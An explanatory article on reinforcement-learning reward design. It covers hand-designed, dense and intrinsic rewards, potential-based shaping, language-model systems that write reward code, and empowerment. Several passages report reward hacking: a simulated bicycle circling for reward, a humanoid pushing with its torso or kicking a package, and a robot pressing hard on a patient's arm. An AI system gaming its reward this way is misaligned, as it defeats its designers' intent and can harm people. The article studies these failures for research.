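# Intrinsic and Hand-Designed Reward Functions: Scalability and Computational Cost

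## What are hand-designed rewards, intrinsic rewards and imitation learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a computer program, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called a reward, and over many attempts it learns to maximize the total. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. People usually design this rule by hand for one task, such as making a simulated body walk forward. They can also use imitation learning, in which the agent learns from recorded demonstrations. A third option is an intrinsic reward, a general rule that isn't tied to any task. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, counts a reward as intrinsic when it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, and not on hidden properties of the environment.

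These approaches differ in how much human effort and computation they require. A hand-designed reward may take people many attempts to get right but then need almost no computation to evaluate, while an intrinsic reward may need a lot of computation even if nobody has to rewrite it.

### A robot on a grid

For example, a robot starts in the south-west corner of a square room with five rows and five columns of cells, and the door is in the north-east corner. At every step the robot takes one of five actions, moving one cell north, south, east or west, or staying put. A move into a wall leaves it where it was.

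The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is the robot's cell. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. The rule may involve chance, for instance "in this cell, go north three times out of four and east otherwise". Each action the robot takes in the room or in a simulation of it is one environment step.

Learning needs a way to compare policies, and the usual yardstick is the expected discounted reward. If r₀ is the reward after the first action, r₁ the reward after the second and so on, the score of a policy π is

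J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

E denotes the average over all randomness in the policy and the world. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot gets 1 for reaching the door and 0 at every other step, and γ is 0.9. The shortest route takes eight moves, so the reward arrives after the eighth action and contributes 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A robot that takes twelve moves scores 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. The discount therefore favours the shorter route without a separate reward for speed.

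The value of a cell is the same sum, started from that cell. Under the best policy, a cell next to the door has value 1, a cell two moves away has 0.9, and the starting corner has 0.48. Many learning algorithms estimate these values from experience and then shift the policy towards actions that lead to cells with higher values. The estimates spread backwards from wherever the robot has found reward. The robot also has to keep trying actions that look worse, since its estimates for cells it has hardly visited may be wrong.

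### Four ways to get the robot to the door

The reward of 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere is a sparse reward. It is easy to write correctly, but the robot can't learn from it until the first success, because every value estimate stays at zero until then. Of the 390,625 possible sequences of eight actions, only 70 end at the door, so a robot that picks actions at random succeeds in eight steps about once in 5,600 tries. Longer attempts improve the odds, but larger rooms make them much worse. In a room ten cells square, the shortest route takes 18 moves, and a random sequence of 18 actions finds the door about once in 78 million tries. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that simple success flags in robotics are also often too sparse for efficient learning.

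A dense reward gives the robot a signal at nearly every step. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form in which the reward is minus the distance between the current state and the goal. On the grid, the distance can be the number of rows plus the number of columns between the robot and the door. The robot starts at distance 8. A first move north or east brings a reward of −7, while staying put or bumping into a wall brings −8, so the reward distinguishes good actions from bad ones after a single step.

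This convenience depends on measuring distance the right way. Suppose somebody builds a partition below the top row, with a gap only at the western end, and the robot is standing directly below the door. By the row-and-column count it is one cell away, but the real route runs west to the gap and back along the top row, and the distance climbs to 5 on the way. With γ at 0.9, the discounted penalties add up to about 17.5 for that trip but only 10 for standing still forever. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay put and never reach the door. Counting moves along open paths instead is a simple fix in a room this small, but somebody has to notice the problem and make the change, which the sparse reward would not have required.

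Dense rewards for more complicated bodies usually add up several terms. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the designers of a simulated walker combined rewards for survival and forward movement with a penalty for control effort. Each term needs a weight, which people tend to find by trial and error.

To provide demonstrations, a person steers the robot to the door while a computer records the person's action in each cell. The simplest kind of imitation learning fits a policy to these records as labelled examples, without using a reward. Suppose the person always drives east along the south wall and then north along the east wall. The recordings then cover eight cells, and the robot has no example for the other sixteen, from which it might have to find the door. Yu and colleagues warn that agents trained only on human examples may act irrationally where examples are missing or poor.

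Inverse reinforcement learning, a less direct method, infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then trains the agent with it. Several different rewards can explain the same behaviour, a difficulty that Yu and colleagues also describe. For example, a robot might follow the route along the two walls because it is rewarded for reaching the door or because it is rewarded for keeping close to walls.

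An intrinsic reward does not depend on the door. One simple version gives the robot 1 whenever it enters a cell for the first time in the current attempt, and 0 otherwise. The best policy visits all 25 cells without retracing its steps, which takes 24 moves. The robot passes through the door's cell along with the others, but gets no reward for stopping there. The rule stays the same if somebody moves the door or adds a partition. This is largely why researchers have hopes for intrinsic rewards. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), for example, starts from the premise that designing a reward function for each environment is not feasible.

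People who do want the robot at the door can mix the two kinds of reward. Yu and colleagues give the common recipe as a weighted sum,

r = λ·r_int + (1 − λ)·r_ext

where r_int is the intrinsic reward, r_ext is the reward for the task, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. With λ at 0.1, each new cell earns the robot 0.1 and the door earns it an extra 0.9. The first part gets it moving around the room before it has ever found the door. Somebody has to choose λ, however, and has to supply the task reward, so the mixture brings some of the design work back.

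### Entropy and mutual information

Counting new cells works because the room has only 25 of them. Many intrinsic rewards are based on more general quantities from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Shannon (1948) founded in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), it is

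H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the logarithm to base 2 makes the unit the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally likely outcomes have log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Shannon's own illustration was the digit wheel of a desk calculator, which has ten positions and so stores about three and a third bits. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is highest when all are equally likely. If the robot picks among its five actions with equal probability, its choice has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

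Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty disappears when an observer learns something else:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Shannon worked through the case of a channel that carries equally likely zeros and ones and flips one symbol in a hundred. This channel conveys 0.919 bits per symbol rather than 0.99, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. If the noise flips half the symbols, the mutual information is zero, because the receiver could guess just as well by tossing a coin.

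The same calculation applies to the robot, with its action as the message and its next cell as the received signal. In the middle of the room, each of the five actions leads to a different cell. An observer who sees where the robot ends up knows which action it took, so the mutual information is the full 2.32 bits. (Belikov gets 2 bits for a central cell because his robot has four moves and cannot stay put.) In a corner, three of the five actions leave the robot where it is, since it can stay or bump into either wall. An observer who sees it still in the corner cannot tell these three apart, so the mutual information falls to about 1.37 bits.

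That last figure depends on how the robot chooses its actions. If it never bumps into the walls and picks with equal probability among staying and the two moves that work, the mutual information in the corner rises to its maximum, log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Shannon called this maximum the capacity of the channel. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states. As an intrinsic reward, it favours states where the agent's actions make the most distinguishable difference.

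### Four kinds of cost

The first drawback of hand-designed rewards is the time people spend designing them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes reward writing as a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy on it, looking at the behaviour and revising the reward. The work is laborious and error-prone even for experts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed other researchers about how they had arrived at their rewards for self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the result satisfied them.

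Demonstration data requires separate human work and a different skill, because people have to do the task, or steer the robot through it, instead of describing it in code. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) distinguishes learning methods by where their data comes from. In trial-and-error learning the agent collects its own by exploring, while in imitation learning a tutor provides it.

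An agent that collects its own data has to take steps in its environment to get it. A simulator may run these steps quickly, but a physical robot that takes ten actions a second needs almost 28 hours for a million of them, and longer if someone has to return it to its starting position after each attempt.

Computation per reward value is the arithmetic needed to produce one reward. For the sparse reward, it is a single comparison between the robot's cell and the door's. For an intrinsic reward, it can include running or training additional neural networks. Total computation also depends on the number of environment steps, so a method that needs little arithmetic per reward can require more computation overall than one that needs a lot.

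For the robot in the room, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| | Design time | Demonstration data | Environment steps | Computation per reward value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | Little: name the door's cell | None | Many, because early attempts rarely succeed | One comparison |
| Dense reward | More: choose a distance, test it, repair it | None | Fewer, if the distance is right | A few additions |
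| Demonstrations, copied directly | Little | Enough runs to cover the cells that matter | Few beyond the recordings | None |
| Intrinsic reward | Little once the general rule exists | None | Depends on whether the rule happens to lead to the door | From one look-up to a long calculation |

People can also use more computation to reduce the human work of designing rewards. Several recent systems do this by having a language model write and revise the reward code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents a run in which the task was to make a simulated robot arm press a button. The language model wrote eight candidate reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each for a million environment steps. The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. This one round of revision used eight million environment steps and saved hours that a person would otherwise have spent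 writing and comparing rewards.

"Scalable" can therefore mean needing little of any one of the four. A simulator can evaluate a dense reward millions of times with little computation, but the reward scales badly in design time if every new task needs a new one. Intrinsic rewards often scale well in design time and badly in computation. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) finds that they are usually more general than the ordinary extra rewards that people add to guide learning, since most do not depend on the domain. It also finds that they are usually more complex, since they often involve the agent's whole training history and additional neural networks.

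The formula of an intrinsic reward can stay fixed while tasks and bodies change. The cost of evaluating that formula may not.

Suppose we replace the robot on the grid with an arm that has seven joints, each of which can take one of five settings at every step. The definition of mutual information between action and next state stays the same, but the number of actions the calculation has to cover rises from 5 to 78,125.

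## Why do hand-designed rewards have to be rewritten for each task and body?

The designer of a dense reward has to choose what it measures, such as the distance to a door or the angle of a joint, and how much each measurement counts. Both choices depend on the task and the body performing it. For example, in *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model*, Philipp, López and Triesch (2026) trained a simulated infant to roll from its back onto its front, using a reward with only three terms.

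### The terms of one dense reward

The infant's body has 46 joint movements that the policy controls. Each attempt lasts at most 500 steps of a hundredth of a second. A number ρ records which way the torso and pelvis face, from −1 when the infant lies on its back to 1 when it lies on its front. The reward at each step is

r = 500, if ρ has reached 0.95

r = 100 × (ρ_new − ρ_old) − 0.02 × Σc², otherwise

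where c is the control value sent to a joint and the sum runs over all 46.

The 500 is a bonus for success, which ends the attempt. The middle term rewards progress. A full roll earns about 195 points from this term at any speed, and the infant loses those points if it falls back. The last term penalizes effort. If every control value were 1, the penalty would be 0.92 points per step.

Philipp and colleagues chose the effort weight of 0.02 by trying several values on a nine-month-old body and keeping the highest one at which more than 90% of the trained policies still learned to roll. The weight sets the size of the penalty for moving relative to what the infant loses by failing. A roll that took 100 steps with every control value at 1 would lose 92 points for effort, well below the bonus. With a weight of 0.2 it would lose 920, more than the bonus and the progress term together, and the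 infant would score higher by lying still than by rolling that way.

Suppose the designers want the infant to crawl. A crawling infant's torso already faces the floor, so this reward would give the infant 500 points before it moved. The designers would need a new success condition and a new progress term, probably based on distance travelled, and they would have to weigh effort against distance instead of rotation. Even to make the infant roll in the opposite direction, they would have to reverse the sign of ρ.

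It is less clear that a new body needs a new reward. Philipp and colleagues used the same reward, with the same weights, for bodies aged one, three, six and nine months. The older bodies succeeded more often, and tests that combined the size of one age with the strength of another showed that this was mostly because they were stronger. A dense reward can therefore work for some different bodies without being rewritten. But all four infant bodies have the same joints in the same arrangement. On a four-legged robot with twelve motors, the effort sum would have 12 terms instead of 46, so the penalty for equally vigorous movement would be about a quarter as large. The robot may also have no separate pelvis to measure.

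Evaluating the reward takes very little computation. Computing it once takes roughly 110 additions, multiplications and comparisons, mostly to square and sum the control values. Over the infant's million training steps, that comes to about 110 million operations, which an ordinary processor can do in around a second. Almost all the computation goes into simulating the physics and training the policy.

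### Adding guidance without changing the best policy

Progress terms can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the reward as written without doing what its designers wanted. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

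Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, the agent gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back. It can then step back and forth forever, gaining 1 point each time.

The remedy is to charge for moving away exactly what the agent earned by moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule, known as potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the task reward

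F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. As before, γ is the discount factor.

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts the same amount. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. The first term approaches zero as T grows, provided the potentials are bounded, or is zero if the attempt ends in a state whose potential is zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's score therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the intuition for the undiscounted case, where the extra rewards around any closed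 loop must add up to zero, so riding in circles earns no extra reward.

The rule also works for the robot behind the partition, which scored highest by standing still when its reward was minus the row-and-column distance to the door. Suppose the task reward is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere, and the potential is minus that same misleading distance. Without shaping, the nine-move trip to the door scores 0.9⁸, or 0.43, and standing still scores 0. Shaping adds 1 to both scores, making them 1.43 and 1, so going to the door is still best.

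But the robot's first few steps still get poor guidance. Moving west, towards the gap in the partition, brings an immediate reward of −0.8, while standing still brings 0.1. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that the agent will find it quickly. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the agent's initial value estimates. The potential is in effect a first guess at how good each state is, and the agent needs time to correct a bad guess.

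The designer still has to guess the potential. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy, but anyone who knew those values would have solved the task already. In the experiments he presents, the agent crosses a grid on which a move goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time. A sensible potential there is minus the row-and-column distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. When the agent also has to collect numbered flags in order, still on a grid, that formula no longer works, and the designer needs a new one that counts the remaining flags.

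Some systems learn a better distance measure instead. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) describes agents in simulated mazes, where the straight-line distance to a goal is a poor guide to the length of the real route. The method builds a graph of the states the agent has visited and learns distances from it. The agents succeeded more often, but training took about twice as long.

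The theorem also doesn't cover everything in a typical dense reward. The infant's progress term is a difference of potentials except that it leaves out γ, so with discounting the cancellation is only approximate. The effort penalty is not a difference of potentials. It grows with every movement and is meant to change which policy is best, from a violent roll to a gentler one. The designers have to decide how gentle the roll should be, since no theorem determines that.

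### Trial and error

Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, tried to replace guesswork about weights with measurements. They worked with simulated human arms, which researchers use to test interfaces before trying them on people. Their main model has 26 muscles, and its reward has much the same structure as the infant's:

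r = w_bonus × bonus − w_distance × distance − w_effort × effort

A single training run can take 12 to 72 hours on a modern workstation, so testing each change to a reward weight takes a lot of computing time. The team trained 517 policies. At that rate, 500 consecutive runs would take between eight months and four years.

In one task, the arm has to press whichever of four coloured buttons matches a display. With only the bonus, it mostly learned to press a single button. With only the distance term, it moved to the correct button but touched it from the side without pressing it. Neither term alone raised the success rate above 25%, but together they brought it close to 100%. The effort term was optional, and when its weight was too high, the arm could stop moving.

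The right weights depended on the task. Selder and colleagues used a bonus weight of 8 for the buttons. The same weight made tracking worse in a second task, where the fingertip follows a moving target and receives the bonus at every step it stays inside the target, so they used 0.5 instead. They chose 30 for typing on a keyboard. For driving a toy car with a joystick, they chose 1 and added a second distance term, because the hand has to reach the joystick before the car can reach its parking space.

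Still, wide ranges of weights worked. Without an effort term, every bonus weight tested between 0.5 and 100 gave perfect scores on the buttons, although raising it from 8 to 100 doubled the training needed, from 12 to 24 million steps. Under the study's guidelines, designers start with a distance term, add a bonus, and keep the bonus small if the agent can collect it repeatedly. They add an effort term only if the movement trembles, and then balance it against the distance term. The typing policy built this way made errors on fewer than 10% of characters after two million steps. Earlier work had needed five million steps and two-stage training. This suggests that much of the usual trial and error is avoidable, at least for aimed arm movements. The study provides little evidence about what happens when the body changes, because all five tasks used an arm.

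Most designers have no such guidelines. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues reported that 92% of the 24 practitioners they surveyed had used trial and error for their most recent reward. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, one hour to design a reward for a small grid world. The agent has to eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

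The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, but 53% submitted one whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative values for the other two combinations. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though its ranking of the four situations looks reasonable. Booth and colleagues traced such mistakes to a habit shared by 83% of the participants, who judged how good each situation was by itself, while the agent maximizes the sum of rewards over time.

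How well a reward works can also depend on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for this world, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and ranked the rewards by how often the agents ate. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A carefully tuned reward may therefore need retuning when the discount factor changes, even if the task and body stay the same. The world is tiny, though, and researchers with more than an hour might have caught more of their own errors.

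### Letting a language model write the reward

Language models now do much of the work of writing and testing a new reward for each task. This weakens the main practical argument for intrinsic rewards, which is that they never have to be rewritten.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for using a language model to write reward functions. The system gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and asked for 16 reward functions. It trained a policy on each one that ran, then scored the policies with the benchmark's own measure of the task. It then gave GPT-4 the reward whose policy scored best, with a summary of how the value of each term had changed during training, and asked for 16 revisions. Each search had five rounds, and the system ran five searches per task, producing up to 400 candidate rewards.

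The resulting rewards matched or beat the expert-written ones on 24 of the 29 tasks, which involved ten robots. The training settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, so the comparison is fair to the experts in that respect. It does not show how the experts would have done with 400 attempts of their own.

But a policy can get a good numerical score and still behave badly. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to push a package to a target. The humanoid kicked or threw the package there when the reward came from Eureka's method. Their system, Reward Design Agent, adds a model that looks at images of the trained policy's behaviour. The system splits the instruction into subtasks, scores how well the policy carries out each one, and uses explanations of those scores to revise the reward code.

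In the package task, an early policy reached the target every time by leaning its torso against the box. The model detected that the hands were barely touching it. The revised reward function multiplied the reward term for moving the box by a measure of contact from both hands, so pushing with the torso alone no longer earned that reward. Over the following rounds, a score for how well the behaviour matched the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

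Lee and colleagues compared their system with a sparse reward, the dense rewards that came with the benchmarks, and Eureka. On 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, the average results were:

| Reward | Success rate | Match with the instruction (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, success only | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Dense, written by people | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 |

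On four harder humanoid tasks, policies trained with human-written dense rewards succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 42% for Reward Design Agent. Eureka's success rate was slightly higher than 42%, but its policies matched the instruction less well, scoring 0.47 against Reward Design Agent's 0.70. Another language model assigned these match scores from videos, so they are less reliable than the success rates.

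*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives a reason for caution about such judges. The study rebuilt 14 published systems in a common framework and compared six of them under similar conditions. Reward Design Agent was less consistent on humanoid and care-robot tasks, where video often does not show whether a robot has done the job. The model that judged the videos was also least accurate on the most successful policies. Of the 30 individual design choices the study tested from such systems, only four clearly helped, and those were simple ones such as summarizing the feedback. Intuitions about how to improve a reward seem unreliable even when a machine carries them out.

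Each search needs many training runs:

| System and tasks | Candidate rewards per search | Environment steps per candidate | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent, tabletop arm | 5 rounds × 4 | 50 million | 1 billion |
| Reward Design Agent, humanoid | 5 rounds × 8 | 10 million | 400 million |
| *A Bird's-Eye View*, most tasks | 5 rounds × 8 | 1 million | 40 million |

A simulator makes searches of this size practical. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 93 searches on humanoid tasks took about 2,200 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, or about a day on one processor per search. A physical robot taking ten actions a second would need 15 months for 400 million steps. Future searches could also need less computing. One system in the comparison trained a single candidate per round and used about a tenth of the steps, and its results were worse by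 less than the researchers had expected.

More candidates help in some cases. In a smaller test, Lee and colleagues raised the number per round from one to eight, and the success rate rose from 0.20 to 1.0. They list the need for a full training run for every candidate among their system's main limitations.

People also still have to define success. Eureka relies on an existing measure of the task, and Reward Design Agent on a written instruction and a model's judgement of the images. An error in either can carry over into the finished policy. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one search produced a robot that scored well on the benchmark's reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

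The rewards these systems produce are still specific to one task. Lee and colleagues print a model-written reward for plugging a charger into a socket. It has eight weights, including 1.5 for grasping the charger, 2 for bringing it near the socket and 8 for success, and six constants that set how quickly the rewards fall off with distance or angle. Nearly all of its terms refer to the charger or the socket. To train a robot to open a door, the system would write another reward and train another 20 policies to find out which version worked.

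## In what sense is an intrinsic reward independent of the world and the agent?

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) objected that people had to design and adjust, case by case, the utility functions that determine which situations a system prefers. They proposed empowerment as an alternative that would work with any sensors and any means of acting.

*Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, a companion paper from the same year, argued that death gives evolution too little feedback to teach a species what to do in every situation. Death is in effect a sparse reward. Animals also rely on general mechanisms such as homeostasis, which keeps quantities like body temperature within limits, but the quantities to regulate differ from species to species.

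The researchers therefore looked for what several specific measures of success have in common. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. In the board game Othello, players with more available moves do better on average. In each case the agent gains options, and the researchers advised, "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

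### The definition

Suppose an agent in state s carries out a sequence of n actions, A, and its sensors then give a reading, O. A sequence a may lead to different readings o by chance, with probabilities p(o|a,s). The n-step empowerment of the state is

E(s) = max I(A;O|s) = max Σ p(a) p(o|a,s) log₂ [ p(o|a,s) / p(o|s) ]

The sum runs over all sequences and readings, and p(o|s) is the overall probability of reading o when the agent picks sequences with probabilities p(a). The maximum is over all choices of p(a), as for any channel capacity. Empowerment is 0 bits for an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading, and 1 bit for an agent that can reliably bring about either of two readings.

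Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that empowerment measures what an agent could do. The agent doesn't have to take the actions that achieve the maximum. A robot that uses empowerment as a reward moves toward states where it is high, and may then stay there. Some recent versions replace fixed action sequences with skills, which can react to what happens along the way, and set the horizon with a discount factor instead of a number of steps.

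Salge and colleagues call empowerment local because an agent can calculate it from how its own surroundings respond, without knowing the whole world. They call it universal because it applies to any agent and world with a probabilistic description, and its values remain comparable even if the agent's body changes completely. They call it task-independent because no goal appears in the formula. The formula's structure should also stay the same in most situations, "apart from minor niche-dependent parameters".

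### Empowerment on the grid

Empowerment is easy to calculate when every sequence of actions has exactly one outcome. Knowing the sequence then leaves no uncertainty about the reading, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the reading. This entropy is highest when all reachable readings are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of readings the agent can produce.

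For the robot in the five-by-five room, whose sensor reports its cell, this means counting the cells it can reach, including the one it is in. In two steps from the centre, the robot can reach 13 cells, which gives log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. From a corner it can reach only 6, which gives 2.58 bits. On open floor, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. If the robot starts in a corner and always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest two-step empowerment, the number of cells it can reach rises from 6 to 8, 11, 12 and then 13. After four moves it is in the middle of the room, where it stays.

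Now suppose that the door in the north-east corner opens onto a straight corridor one cell wide. The robot can then reach two corridor cells from that corner, so the corner's empowerment rises to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Or suppose the robot is given a gripper, a sensor for the gripper's position, and a sixth action that switches the gripper between open and closed. From the centre, the robot can still end up in any of 13 cells with the gripper as it was, or it can use one of its two steps to switch the gripper and end up in any of 5 cells, for a total of 18 outcomes.

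| Change | Two-step action sequences | Outcomes from the centre | Outcomes from the north-east corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 13 (3.70 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) |
| Door opens onto a corridor | 25 | 13 (3.70 bits) | 8 (3.00 bits) |
| Gripper, with a sensor for it | 36 | 18 (4.17 bits) | 9 (3.17 bits) |
| Gripper, without a sensor for it | 36 | 13 (3.70 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) |

The rule behind every entry is the same, and only the world or the robot has changed.

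Klyubin and colleagues made the same point with a box on an endless grid. With five steps and no box, the agent can reach 61 cells from anywhere, which gives 5.93 bits. An immovable box blocked some routes and lowered the values near it to as little as 5.86 bits. When the agent could push the box and sense where it was, the values near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, equivalent to about 220 outcomes, because the agent could finish in the same cell with the box in different places. When it could push the box but not sense it, the value was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box.

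Tools can have a similar effect. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) includes a grid world where an agent can enter parts of a room only if it carries a key. An agent trained to maximize empowerment fetches the key without needing an added reward for doing so, then goes to the middle of the room.

In the companion paper from 2005, the agent's body changes. An evolutionary search chose sensors for an agent near a signal source, ranking them by four-step empowerment minus a tiny penalty for each point at which the sensor sampled the signal. Close to the source, the search found sensors that recorded roughly how far the agent was from the source and in which direction, while further away it found sensors that recorded only the direction.

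### What does not follow from the definition

These examples support the claim that the formula can stay the same when the world or the agent changes, but not that the resulting behaviour will be useful or that the calculation will take the same amount of computation.

The robot's place in the middle of the room is useless if people want it at the door, and two-step empowerment leads it away from the door even after the corridor opens. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximizing empowerment won't seek out a goal state whose empowerment is low. Belikov warns that such an agent may also get stuck playing with a switch that has many settings, since the switch is easy to control and each setting has a distinguishable outcome.

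The amount of computation can change too. The gripper raised the number of two-step sequences from 25 to 36, and a longer horizon raises it much faster.

Even the claim that the formula is independent of the world and the agent needs some qualification. To compute a value, someone has to choose which readings count, how far ahead to look, how much noise to assume and how large the actions may be.

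### Which variables count?

Klyubin and colleagues raised this problem themselves, using the example of turning a page. Turning it with the left hand or the right has the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling of the moving hand counts too. They decided to count whatever the agent perceives, so that no outside observer has to decide which effects matter.

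This is a reasonable answer for an animal, because evolution has already supplied the sensors. For a robot, it leaves the decision to whoever chooses the sensors and which of their readings to include in the calculation. In the table above, leaving out the gripper's position removes the gripper's whole contribution. Salge and colleagues suggest using this choice to steer an agent. For example, a designer could make the agent concentrate on changing its location by computing empowerment from a location sensor alone.

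The designer also has to decide how much the agent knows about its current situation. Suppose a room contains a lamp and two buttons. In half of such rooms the left button turns the lamp on and the right one turns it off, and in the other half the wiring is reversed. An agent that can't tell the two kinds of room apart has an empowerment of 0 bits, because the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whichever button the agent presses. An agent that knows the wiring has 1 bit. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer on measures of this kind, distinguishes context-free empowerment, which averages over situations, from context-dependent empowerment, which an agent needs if it uses empowerment to choose actions.

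### How far ahead?

With a horizon of one step, the robot's empowerment depends only on whether there is a wall next to it. With eight steps, the robot can get from any cell of the five-by-five room to any other, so every cell has an empowerment of log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, and the robot has no reason to prefer one over another. The useful horizons are between these two and depend on the size of the room.

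Salge and colleagues call the general problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Agents that can sense and do everything find no structure in the world, because all states offer them equally many options. The same thing happens if the sensor records every past action, because each sequence of actions then leads to a different reading, wherever the agent starts.

The companion paper from 2005 gives an example of this in its search for the best set of movements. When each movement could cover at most four cells in any direction, the highest empowerment the search found was 4 bits near the signal source and 2.81 bits further out. When Klyubin and colleagues allowed longer jumps, empowerment reached 4 bits, the most the agent's 16-state sensor could register, from all six starting positions.

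Changing the horizon can also change the preferred state. *The Geometry of Empowerment* includes a room with a narrow door between its two halves. With a discount factor of 0.5, which gives most of the weight to the near future, the cells with the highest empowerment in one layout were in the middle of each half. With a factor of 0.95, they were at the door, where the agent could commit to either half.

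### Why can empowerment be infinite?

On a grid, the number of cells puts a limit on empowerment. Joint angles and motor forces are continuous, and there the limit can disappear. Belikov illustrates this with a world in which the next state is simply the action plus noise:

S′ = A + ε

Suppose that the action A and the noise ε are independent and normally distributed, with variances P and N. The entropy of a normally distributed quantity with variance v is ½ log₂(2πev). The next state has variance P + N, and once the action is known only the noise remains, so

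I(A;S′) = ½ log₂(2πe(P + N)) − ½ log₂(2πeN) = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

If P is the largest variance the actions may have, this is also the channel capacity, because no other distribution of actions with the same variance conveys more information.

If a robot sets a joint to angles with a standard deviation of 10 degrees and reads them back with an error of 1 degree, P/N is 100 and the empowerment is 3.33 bits, as if the robot could choose among ten clearly distinguishable positions. With an error of 0.1 degrees, it is 6.64 bits, or about a hundred positions. Every further tenfold improvement in the sensor adds another 3.32 bits, and the value also grows without limit as the joint swings more widely. With no error, the value is infinite because the robot could, in principle, encode any message in the decimal places of a single angle, though this would not help it with a task such as opening a door.

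Physical robots have noisy sensors and limited motors, so their builders can measure some of these quantities. A simulator has no natural noise level. It computes positions to many decimal places, so almost every sequence of actions gives a different reading. As Salge and colleagues point out, empowerment can then reach the logarithm of the number of available sequences, which makes it meaningless.

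Belikov recommends restricting the range of actions and adding noise to the actions or observations. Both remedies work, but somebody has to choose the range and the amount of noise, and that choice can change what the agent does as well as the scale of the results. In a simulation described by Salge and colleagues, an agent that maximized empowerment typically swung a motorized pendulum up and balanced it upright. When the researchers raised the limit on the motor's power in the calculation, the pendulum could instead remain hanging.

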